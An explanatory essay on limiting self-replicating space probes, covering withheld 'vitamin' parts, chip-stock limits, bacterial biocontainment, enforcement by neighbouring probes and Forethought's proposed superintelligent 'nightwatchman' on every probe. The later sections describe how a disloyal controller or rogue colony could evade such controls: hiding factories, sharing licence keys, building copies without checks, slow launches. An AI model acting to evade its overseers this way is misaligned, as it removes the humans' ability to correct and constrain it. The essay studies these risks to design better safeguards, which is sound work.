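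Engineers call the parts that a self-replicating machine must get from outside "vitamin parts", because humans likewise can't make vitamin C and have to eat it. Microchips top most lists of these parts. They weigh very little, but the machinery that makes them weighs several tons. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chipmaking machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, so an early space factory would do better to bring its chips from home.

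Designers normally try to close such gaps by adding a machine to make the missing part, then adding more machines when the new one needs parts nobody can make yet. An origin that wanted to control copying would leave one gap open on purpose.

The parts a probe can't make for itself can be a tiny share of its mass. If a probe as heavy as Freitas's, which is 107,000 tons without fuel, needed 100 grams of imported chips, it would make 99.9999999% of its own mass but still couldn't copy itself after the chips ran out.

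### Supplied materials and broadcast instructions

Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design makes it unable to survive mutation or to evolve, and it doesn't compete with living things for resources. The two main ways they recommend to achieve this are the vitamin architecture, in which essential materials come only from outside the replicator, and the broadcast architecture, in which its instructions come only from outside.

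Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, are a natural example of the vitamin architecture. They have their own DNA and multiply by dividing, but most of the genes they need have moved to the cell's nucleus, so the cell has to supply the proteins those genes encode. Freitas and Merkle mention three proteins in the outer membrane that a mitochondrion needs to divide. If any is missing, it grows into one giant mitochondrion instead.

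The best vitamin would be something a machine needs only for copying. Freitas and Merkle designed a molecular assembler that comes close. It can make products out of carbon and hydrogen without any vitamin, but to build another assembler it has to import 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for the tips of the new machine's tools. Its owner can withhold those atoms without interrupting its other work. Chips are less suitable because a probe also needs them for repairs and can put a spare one into an unlicensed copy.

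In the broadcast architecture, a central computer holds the plan and sends out one instruction at a time, which each constructor carries out without storing it. Thousands of constructors can follow the same broadcast, and they all stop when the computer stops. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messages and up to ten million ribosomes use them to build proteins.

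This works well in a workshop, where the operator can see what has gone wrong and change the next instruction. It might also work on the Moon, since a radio signal takes less than three seconds to get there and back, and the NASA group considered running a lunar factory from Earth. A signal takes 12 years to travel between Tau Ceti and Earth, so if a drill jams there, the instruction to free it arrives 24 years later.

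The origin could send the whole program without waiting for replies. At 1,000 bits per second, the 10^12 bits that the NASA group estimated for its factory would take about 32 years to send. But the program would then have to include instructions in advance for every jam and every unusual piece of ore. One broadcast also suits many constructors only if they are doing the same job with the same materials, which is possible in a workshop, but the rocks will differ from star to star.

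### A receiver with a memory

Freitas and Merkle describe the purest form of the broadcast architecture, in which machines have no onboard computing or data storage. A machine that simple can't verify signatures, so it would follow instructions from anyone with the right transmitter. An interstellar probe can't be that simple, because it needs computers and memory to navigate, repair itself and deal with problems during the years between messages.

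If the probe has memory, it can record the broadcast and reuse it without the origin, just as it can reuse a decrypted plan. The 10^12 bits would fit on a 125-gigabyte memory card.

Leaving out the memory wouldn't solve this permanently, because the constructors can build whatever the broadcast describes. Freitas and Merkle count this flexibility as an advantage, since the operator can quickly switch the constructors to a new product. But the new product could be a memory, and an outsider would need to control the broadcast only long enough to have one built.

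Physical parts don't have this weakness, because a probe can copy a message any number of times but needs a chip factory to copy a chip. Of the two architectures, only the vitamin one has a reasonable chance of working at another star.

### A probe that brings its electronics

Engineers have designed a probe that depends on vitamin parts, though for practical reasons and not to control copying. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that would copy itself from asteroid material. A robotic arm collects metal dust, which the probe mixes with a binder to make a "metal clay". A 3D printer turns the clay into flat structural parts, and the arm assembles them.

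The probe makes its own mechanical parts, including those of the printer and the mining equipment. It brings its computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, power cables and optical parts from Earth. Of each copy's 70 kilograms, the probe makes 47 and brings 23, which Borgue and Hein round to 70% closure. They think engineers could build it within about ten years. A probe launched with 230 kilograms of these supplies could make ten copies before it had to stop.

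Higher closure makes self-replication more economical. An ordinary probe, with no factory on board, would weigh only about 25 kilograms, so each copy saves little launch weight. Borgue and Hein calculate that self-replication becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies at 70% closure, but after only four at 90%. An origin that keeps closure low to keep control therefore gives up some of the launch savings that are a reason to use replicators.

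This probe also can't leave the solar system, because it runs on sunlight. A nuclear version would need uranium or thorium, which make up only 0.1 to 0.35 parts per million of asteroid rock. Even at the lower figure, an asteroid about 200 metres across would contain a ton, which a large factory could extract over centuries. Scarcity would slow the probe down without stopping it, so nuclear fuel is not a natural vitamin.

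### Cutting off supplies on the Moon

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) proposed two separate supplies of materials that people could withhold from self-replicating machines on the Moon.

The first supply is ordinary salt, which Earth would have to send because the Moon has very little sodium or chlorine. The machines would use the salt mainly to process minerals. Without it, they couldn't make clear glass, silicone plastics and oils, or one of the main types of magnet for their motors. The second supply is tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which a central mine near the lunar south pole would extract from asteroid material. Without these metals, the machines couldn't make tool steel, light sensors or the electronics that Ellery and Eiben planned for them.

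Cutting off the salt wouldn't stop the machines at once, because their chemistry recycles it. They could keep running until losses used up their supply, but they would have trouble multiplying, since each new machine needs its own. Cutting off the metals works only if the machines can't go to the pole and mine the ore themselves.

Ellery and Eiben also acknowledge that the salt method wouldn't work on Mars and that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew. They considered having one central factory build all the machines, which would give the most control, but rejected it because it would remove most of the benefit of self-replication. They warn that partial control is more dangerous than none, because it creates an illusion of control.

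In 2022 Ellery revisited these proposals and concluded that only the error-correcting codes, not the supply cut-offs, would apply to an interstellar probe. That is surely right for delivered supplies. An element scarce at one star may be common at the next, and nobody is nearby to run a depot. A package travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would take 1,200 years to reach Tau Ceti. If the origin has to send a package to every star, it may as well send a finished probe.

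The objection is weaker if the first probe carries all the vitamin parts that its descendants will ever have.

### How far a fixed stock goes

Suppose the first probe carries one million chips, including those in its own computers, and every probe needs 100. If *S* is the stock and *c* is the number each probe needs, the number of probes can't exceed

*S* / *c* = 1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000.

This limit holds however anyone alters the software. It doesn't depend on a signature, a gate or the controller's loyalty, because no program can turn one chip into two, whereas a probe could lengthen a counter in its memory. (The limit applies to the number of probes that exist at one time. A new probe can reuse the chips from a dead one.)

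Each probe's share of the stock also shrinks with every generation, which limits the damage a single disloyal probe can do. If each probe keeps 100 chips and divides the rest equally between two children, the stock lasts for 12 generations after the first probe and is enough for 8,191 probes in all. A probe in the tenth of those generations receives about 877 chips, so it can make only seven unlicensed copies unless it takes chips from other probes.

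To supply 100 billion probes across the whole galaxy, the origin would need a stock of 10 trillion chips. At one gram each, they would weigh 10 million tons, or about 93 times as much as Freitas's whole probe without fuel. Borgue and Hein's design needs 23 kilograms of supplies per copy, which would bring the total to 2.3 billion tons.

| Chips in the stock | Mass at 1 gram each | Most probes at one time | Reach with one probe per star |
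|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 ton | 10,000 | About 85 light-years |
| 10 million | 10 tons | 100,000 | About 185 light-years |
| 10 trillion | 10 million tons | 100 billion | The whole galaxy |

Near the Sun, doubling the distance explored takes in eight times as many stars, so it requires eight times as many chips. A larger stock also weakens control, because unlicensed probes can use the same chips. A stock large enough for 100 billion licensed probes could instead supply 100 billion unlicensed ones. A stock of one million chips would allow at most 10,000 unlicensed probes, but the origin could explore only its own neighbourhood.

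The origin could divide the galaxy's stock of chips among 10 million first probes, one ton each. No single line of probes could then exceed 10,000 without taking chips from another line. But the origin would have to launch 10 million probes, which self-replication was supposed to make unnecessary.

The number of chips per probe could also change. If the origin adds 100 spares for each probe's repairs, a disloyal line can use them to double its numbers. If somebody redesigns the probe to run on ten chips, one million chips are enough for 100,000 probes. The origin should therefore calculate the limit by dividing the stock by the fewest chips a working copy could need, but it may not know that number. If a probe can do without chips or learn to make them, the stock no longer limits the number of probes.

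### Whether a probe could make or replace its chips

Making chips from rock would be very hard. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) argues that the last few percent of closure contain the items that are hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and electrical insulation. A modern chip factory draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Marinko thinks that fitting such a factory into a 500-kilogram seed, or even a 100-ton one, may be "the entire problem".

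Estimates of 90–96% closure don't remove this doubt. Marinko attributes them to the NASA study, but Freitas and Merkle connect them with space factories that don't replicate. The estimates also measure closure by mass, so a few grams of chips hardly affect them.

Marinko has similar doubts about much simpler steps. On Earth, nearly every way of concentrating ore uses gravity, water or air. Magnetic and electrostatic sorting could replace these methods in principle, but both work poorly on the fine, charged dust that covers asteroids. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which must themselves be made in a furnace. Most wire insulation is plastic made from oil.

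Some of these problems look easier than others. Readers of Marinko replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, and that some meteorites are 3–5% organic material, which could be a source of plastics. In any case, a probe that can copy everything except its chips must already have solved the problems of ore, furnaces and insulation, so it would have a working industry that lacked only chip production.

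Full closure is clearly possible on a large enough scale. Freitas and Merkle report the engineer George Friedman's point that all the factories in the United States together can make more factories of the same kinds. A probe's industry needn't stay small, since Freitas's seed would grow for about 500 years. A probe that has just landed probably can't make a chip, but a large industrial complex with a capable controller and a thousand years to experiment might well be able to.

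The probe may also find a substitute for a part it cannot make. Ellery and Eiben planned to build the electronics of their lunar machines from vacuum tubes, because a replicator could make those from local tungsten, nickel and glass. As of 2019, the two researchers had not yet printed a working tube. Tubes are bulky, but a simple processor called the 8051 needs only about 2,200 logic gates. At five tubes per gate, that would be 11,000 tubes, fewer than the roughly 18,000 in ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945.

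A vacuum-tube computer would be slow and probably too weak to run an intelligent controller. But a probe doesn't need intelligence to follow a blueprint, and it can spend centuries building a copy. The limit on the number of copies therefore holds only if the designers are right that nothing simpler can do the chip's job.

Chips also deteriorate with age. Marinko notes that engineers have almost no data on machines older than about 50 years. Over thousands of years, atoms slowly move through solder joints and thin films, and radiation damages the materials. This would happen to chips on a shelf too, so the stock would shrink even if nobody used it. That would stop licensed probes as well as unlicensed ones. An origin that wanted its probes to last might have to let them make their own chips, which would remove the limit on copying.

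### Bacteria with the same two kinds of safeguard

Biologists have tested both removable checks and necessary inputs in bacteria as ways to keep engineered microbes from multiplying outside the places where people use them.

One method is a kill switch, a genetic circuit that kills the cell in the wrong conditions. In 2016 Clement Chan and colleagues built a kill switch called Deadman in *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The cell dies unless the experimenters supply a chemical that keeps the switch off. Like the gate in probe 17, a kill switch is an extra device that the cell can live without. *Diagnosing and engineering gut microbiomes* notes that mutations can disable the toxin genes that many kill switches depend on. Selection then favours the mutants, which makes kill switches some of the hardest circuits to keep working, according to *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for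 engineered microbes*.

In work published in 2015, two groups instead tried to make *E. coli* depend on an artificial nutrient. Cells build proteins from 20 standard amino acids by reading three-letter words in their genes, and a few of these words mean "stop". Both groups used *E. coli* that no longer used one stop word, and gave that word a new meaning, "insert an artificial amino acid". They then put it into genes the cell can't live without.

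In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design* (2015), Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues used a computer to redesign essential proteins around the artificial amino acid. Natural amino acids fit poorly in its place because their sizes and shapes are so different. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* lists six essential genes that the group altered this way. *Genetic Code Expansion* describes the best strain from the other group, Rovner and colleagues, who put the new word into three essential genes at positions important to the proteins' function.

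Rovner and colleagues cultured about 100 billion cells of that strain. They detected no escape in a week on solid food or in 20 days in liquid, according to *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*. *Xenomicrobiology* gives a rate of fewer than 6 escapes per trillion cells for the strains from both groups. At that rate, an experimenter would have to test about 170 billion cells to expect one escape.

A third experiment shows that the escape rate depends on what the nutrient does. The strain in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* also needs an artificial amino acid, but only to make the antidote to its own toxin. If a mutation disables the toxin, the cell no longer needs the antidote. About one cell escaped per 71,000 divisions. That rate is more than two million times the upper limit for the 2015 strains, although the researchers counted escapes differently.

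If probes lost their dependence as often as this third strain did, 100 billion copies would include about 1.4 million losses. At the upper limit for the 2015 strains, the expected number would be 0.6, which would still leave a substantial chance of at least one unlicensed line.

In 2026, *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* described 18 strains, each with an essential gene that works only in the presence of the drug theophylline. Between 2 and 29 cells per million escaped this dependence, though most of these figures are the lowest the test could detect, so the true rates may be lower. The drug switches the gene on but doesn't become part of the protein, so a mutation that leaves the gene permanently on could be enough for a cell to escape.

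Another approach adds a second safeguard that kills cells when the first one fails. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* (2025) reports fewer than one escape per 10 billion cells in the laboratory, but an estimated one per 10 million after the bacteria passed through mice. The escape rate under controlled conditions can therefore be far lower than the rate elsewhere, and a probe would spend thousands of years in conditions nobody could test beforehand.

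*Microbiome-guided rhizosphere engineering for sustainable remediation of agricultural soil contaminants* (2026) describes a kill switch that seemed several orders of magnitude less effective when researchers counted surviving genes instead of living colonies. The switch stopped the cells from growing but left much of their DNA intact, so other microbes could still pick it up. Similarly, a probe that had stopped working would leave its chips and blueprint for another probe to salvage.

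US guidelines recommend an escape rate below one in 100 million cells. *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch* notes that a millilitre of dense culture can contain that many, so the standard is too weak for industry. A 2025 commentary, *Biocontainment efficacy redefined*, concludes that a rate of zero may be impossible to achieve or guarantee.

Bacteria escape their dependence on the artificial amino acid through random mutation, not planning. A cell with six altered genes would need several changes to become independent, most of them useless or harmful on their own, and mutation seldom produces them all together. A probe's controller could redesign the parts that depend on the missing supply one at a time, just as it could with scattered controls. The low escape rates in bacteria are good evidence that a necessary input protects against accidents,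 but they don't show how long it would hold back a controller trying to replace it.

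## Enforcement by other machines

A builder can leave the check out of a new probe, but existing probes still have it. Suppose probe 30 is at Tau Ceti when an unknown probe arrives. Probe 30 requests the new arrival's licence and tests it with its own verifier and its own copy of the origin's public key. If the signature fails, probe 30 can act against the new arrival, even if the new arrival has no verifier.

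If a copy doesn't check its own licence, the restraint has to come from other machines that inspect it. Neighbours could refuse supplies to an unlicensed copy, stop it from launching, or destroy it. Refusing supplies works only if the copy needs something it can't mine, such as chips from a shared stock. Stopping a launch requires a neighbour at the same star. Destroying the copy requires superior force, which a lone neighbour soon loses if it is slow to notice, since ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand.

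### What a licence tells a neighbour

The licences described so far are public messages, so a stranger could present one it had overheard. To identify probe 18, its licence would have to include a second public key, whose secret key only probe 18 holds. The stranger could then prove that it holds the secret key, as a sealed module does in attestation. If the proof and the licence both pass, probe 30 has verified that the origin permitted a probe 18 of a certain design and that the stranger holds probe 18's secret key.

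Probe 30 still can't verify whether the stranger matches that design. Probe 18 could also give its secret key to a hundred unlicensed twins, and each would pass the test. Neighbours could expose the twins by comparing records, since probe 18 can't be at two stars in the same year, but the records take years to travel between stars.

Even an honest answer covers only what a probe has done so far. Probe 18 could pass every inspection, settle at an empty star, and build from *D′* a century later. Its licence would still be valid, because the origin did permit probe 18. The origin could sign a notice withdrawing the licence, but only after hearing of the offence, and the notice would have to reach the neighbours in time.

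A missing licence is more useful evidence. Being unlicensed is itself the offence, so the neighbour doesn't have to predict what the stranger will do, which no inspector can do in every case. The neighbour can still make mistakes, because the stranger might be a licensed probe with a damaged memory or come from another civilization that has never heard of the origin.

Neighbours can also fail to act. They share a blueprint, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, which makes them more likely to fail together. If their failures were independent, three neighbours that each had a 10% chance of letting an unlicensed copy pass would all do so only once in a thousand cases. An unlicensed copy that can plan will also go where it has no neighbours, so somebody would have to chase it.

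### Chasing a fugitive

Let the fugitive fly at speed *v* and the pursuer at a higher speed *w*, and let the pursuer leave the same star after a delay *D*. The fugitive is then *vD* ahead, and the gap closes at *w* − *v*, so the chase lasts

*vD* / (*w* − *v*).

Suppose the fugitive flies at half the speed of light (0.5*c*) and the pursuer leaves 1,000 years later at 0.9*c*. The fugitive then has a lead of 500 light-years, which shrinks by 0.4 light-years per year. The chase takes 1,250 years by the origin's clocks and ends 1,125 light-years from the origin. A sphere of that radius contains more than ten million stars, so the pursuer must also know which way the fugitive went.

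Distance may cause the delay. If the nearest enforcer is 1,000 light-years behind the fugitive's starting point, the news takes 1,000 years to reach the enforcer. By then the fugitive is 1,500 light-years ahead, and the chase takes another 3,750 years.

A pursuer that flies at the same speed as the fugitive can't close the gap while the fugitive keeps going. If both fly at 0.9*c*, the pursuer stays 900 light-years behind.

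A fugitive that stops to replicate is much easier to catch. Suppose it flies at 0.5*c* between stars 5 light-years apart and spends 500 years at each one building a copy, then flies on while the copy heads elsewhere. When the pursuer leaves in year 1,000, the fugitive is at its second star, 10 light-years away, and will stay until year 1,020. A pursuer at 0.9*c* arrives in year 1,011. But the copy from the first star is somewhere else, so one pursuer isn't enough to catch both.

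After a delay of 5,000 years there would be 512 fugitives, none more than 50 light-years from home. If a large industrial civilization knew where they were, it could send 512 pursuers and reach them all within 56 years. Pursuit could therefore work, but a single missed fugitive could restart the line. A fugitive that expected pursuit could also fly several hundred light-years before it built anything.

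Pursuers that have to multiply on the way lose most of their advantage, because they must stop too. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* also considers pursuers that stop less often. These could overtake some of the fugitives, but only in one direction, while the rest spread out in the others. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, Nicholson and Forgan (2013) agree with Wiley that equally fast predators would struggle to catch prey that keeps moving outward.

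A radio warning travels faster than any pursuer and can alert enforcers already stationed at the stars ahead. If a fugitive travels at 0.5*c*, a warning sent 1,000 years after it leaves overtakes it after another 1,000 years. One sent after a year overtakes it a year later, long before the fugitive reaches a star. Warnings would need signatures so that nobody could use a false warning against a licensed probe. But a warning achieves nothing beyond the frontier, where there are no enforcers to receive it.

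### Enforcers that feed on their targets

An origin could let its enforcers replicate by consuming unlicensed copies, so that their numbers would rise with the number of targets. They would then resemble the mutant predators that some authors expected to thin out the probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested how well predators would do this, using equations that biologists developed for animals. At each star, *R* is the number of prey probes and *P* the number of predators, both in thousands:

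d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP*

Here *b* is the prey's birth rate, *K* is the number of prey that local resources can support, *a* is the rate at which predators destroy prey, *e* is the rate at which they turn prey into new predators, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Forgan also let both kinds of probe travel among 500 simulated stars.

At a single star, the predators' numbers hold steady only when *eR* equals *m*, so the prey settle at *R* = *m*/*e*. In Forgan's main example, *e* and *m* are both 1 and *K* is 20, so the predators reduce the prey from a possible 20,000 to about 1,000. More efficient predators would leave fewer prey but would not eliminate them, because predators starve as prey become scarce.

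Both populations oscillated and then settled when all 500 stars had the same conditions, but the totals kept oscillating, with a main period of almost nine million years, when the prey's growth rate varied from star to star. Large numbers of prey survived in every version. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also argues that such populations would oscillate rather than die out.

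That conclusion depends on whether the predators need prey to grow. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that a mutated probe would probably still be able to mine. When they let the predators also grow without prey, at a rate higher than their death rate, the prey died out and the predators multiplied exponentially.

Prey also survive in the simpler equations partly because, as Chen and colleagues note, the equations let a population recover from numbers so small that a real one would already be extinct.

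Enforcers that get material only from unlicensed copies will dwindle as those copies become scarce, and may leave some behind. Enforcers that can also mine could destroy the rest, but they would be a growing population of replicators with nothing to limit them. Putting a check in each enforcer would not solve this, because an enforcer could also build copies without the check.

Neither model includes planning. Intelligent enforcers could share information, hunt together and stop when told to, so these models' numbers don't apply to them. But they would have to be loyal to stop on command, and equations for predators can't show how to make them loyal.

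### A nightwatchman in every colony

Chasing fugitives works badly because it starts after they have left. The alternative is to have an enforcer at every star before anyone there can build a probe. To do this, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought on 26 August 2026, proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people's rights.

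Forethought took the nightwatchman idea from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The supplement proposes giving people property rights over distant resources, and suggests that one way to enforce those rights might be to put a nightwatchman on all colonizing probes, to "prevent the colony from sending out probes to seize space resources" belonging to others.

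Similar ideas preceded *AI 2040*. The AI safety researcher Avi Parrack had proposed powerful but verifiably restrained enforcers, a proposal Forethought also credits. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a version for Earth that would keep the peace between countries, prevent rival superintelligences and stop anyone from sending out probes too early. It mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering something very similar in 2022.

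Forethought developed the supplement's suggestion into a fuller plan. The nightwatchman would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" in its colony, meaning that nothing else there could defeat it. It would require every departing probe to carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would also prevent wasteful races for territory, attempts to cause astronomical amounts of suffering, and any experiment that might destroy the universe, if physics allows one. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves.

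The nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from legitimate authorities, and could verify them by signature, as a loyal probe verifies its orders.

### Could a colony build a probe without one?

The nightwatchman, like the check, is part of the probe, and a constructor that can build a probe with a nightwatchman can almost certainly build one without it. Forethought's plan relies on the nightwatchman already in the colony to stop such a probe from leaving.

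The protection then passes from colony to colony:

1. People at home make sure that the first probe carries a working nightwatchman.
2. When the probe arrives, the nightwatchman controls the only factory at that star.
3. As the colony grows, the nightwatchman stays stronger than everything else in it.
4. The nightwatchman inspects each departing probe and its copy of the nightwatchman. The next colony then begins at step 2.

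A superintelligent nightwatchman is a better safeguard than the sealed module, which depends on a factory it can't monitor. The nightwatchman runs or watches the factory, so nobody else can secretly alter the copy. A reference monitor must always be invoked, be hard to tamper with, and be small enough to test completely. The nightwatchman meets the first two requirements by dominating the colony, but a superintelligence is far too large to test completely.

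Forethought thinks that the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility. Whether that is enough depends on how small a self-replicating factory can be. Freitas's seed weighed 443 tons, and someone could hide that in an asteroid belt. If the nightwatchman commands a billion tons of industry, the hidden factory needs about 21 doublings to match it. The nightwatchman must detect it before then, while it is still fairly small.

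Leaving the star is harder to hide. Accelerating 443 tons to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 2 × 10^20 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in four months. Even a 10-kilogram seed would need about as much energy as a one-megaton bomb releases. Every escaping probe must launch, so the nightwatchman can concentrate on whatever can supply that much energy.

A 10-kilogram seed could escape at the speed of Voyager 1 using a few hundred kilowatt-hours, but it would take almost 90,000 years to travel 5 light-years. In Kowald's example without the decline, licensed probes advance more than 400 light-years in that time, so a nightwatchman would probably already be there when the seed arrived. For this reason, Forethought says that very slow probes pose no threat. It also advises against sending fast probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower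 nightwatchmen that arrive late.

Control of launches and large industry is therefore a good answer to the objection that colonists could leave the nightwatchman out. But this control doesn't restrain the nightwatchman itself, which can build any probe. The loyalty dilemma now applies to the nightwatchman, and a disloyal one would be worse than a disloyal probe because it starts out stronger than everything around it.

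### What the proposal requires and what it costs

Forethought wants every nightwatchman to enforce the rules with "100% reliability", defined in a footnote as an expected number of failures far below one across all civilizations and the whole future. With 100 billion colonies in one galaxy, keeping the expected number at 0.01 would require a failure rate of 10^-13 per colony over the colony's entire life. Forethought envisions billions of galaxies with millions of inhabited stars in each, which would require a rate of 10^-17 or less. It hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will make this possible. Those methods work well against random faults, but formal verification only shows that software matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

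Identical nightwatchmen would also share any bug, and all of them would hold overwhelming power. Forethought suggests using very different designs to enforce the same rules, but acknowledges that each additional design is another chance of a flaw. If each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that lets probes escape, using ten designs in different colonies instead of one everywhere raises the chance of at least one such flaw from 1% to almost 10%, though fewer colonies would be affected. Where one escape can start an unlimited line of probes, varying the design between colonies therefore increases the risk.

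Putting two different designs in every colony, each able to block a launch, would help more. A probe could escape only if both were flawed, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the flaws are independent. The version for Earth includes a similar option, in which American and Chinese systems watch each other's countries. But two nightwatchmen might disagree, and adding the second adds another machine that could try to take over.

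The surveillance would have to be extensive, since the nightwatchman must detect secret weapons, secret launches and plots against itself. Forethought accepts that this conflicts with some ideas of freedom and privacy. It hopes nightwatchmen could watch industry rather than individuals, and suggests they could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has put galaxies out of one another's reach.

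The hardest drawback to reverse is a bad set of rules. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could end moral and social progress everywhere, while rogue colonies will get round rules that are too narrow and rewrite those that are too easy to change. Forethought therefore calls for long reflection before the rules are final, even if that delays the first launch.

People already disagree about what the nightwatchmen should protect. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that tradable claims to galaxies would make one decade's inequality of wealth permanent. It proposes allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years at first and deciding on more distant regions later. An enforcer that nobody can defeat would preserve either scheme, along with its mistakes.

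Forethought's support depends on whether people can prove that a nightwatchman will enforce only its narrow rules. If such strong guarantees turn out to be impossible, Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea.
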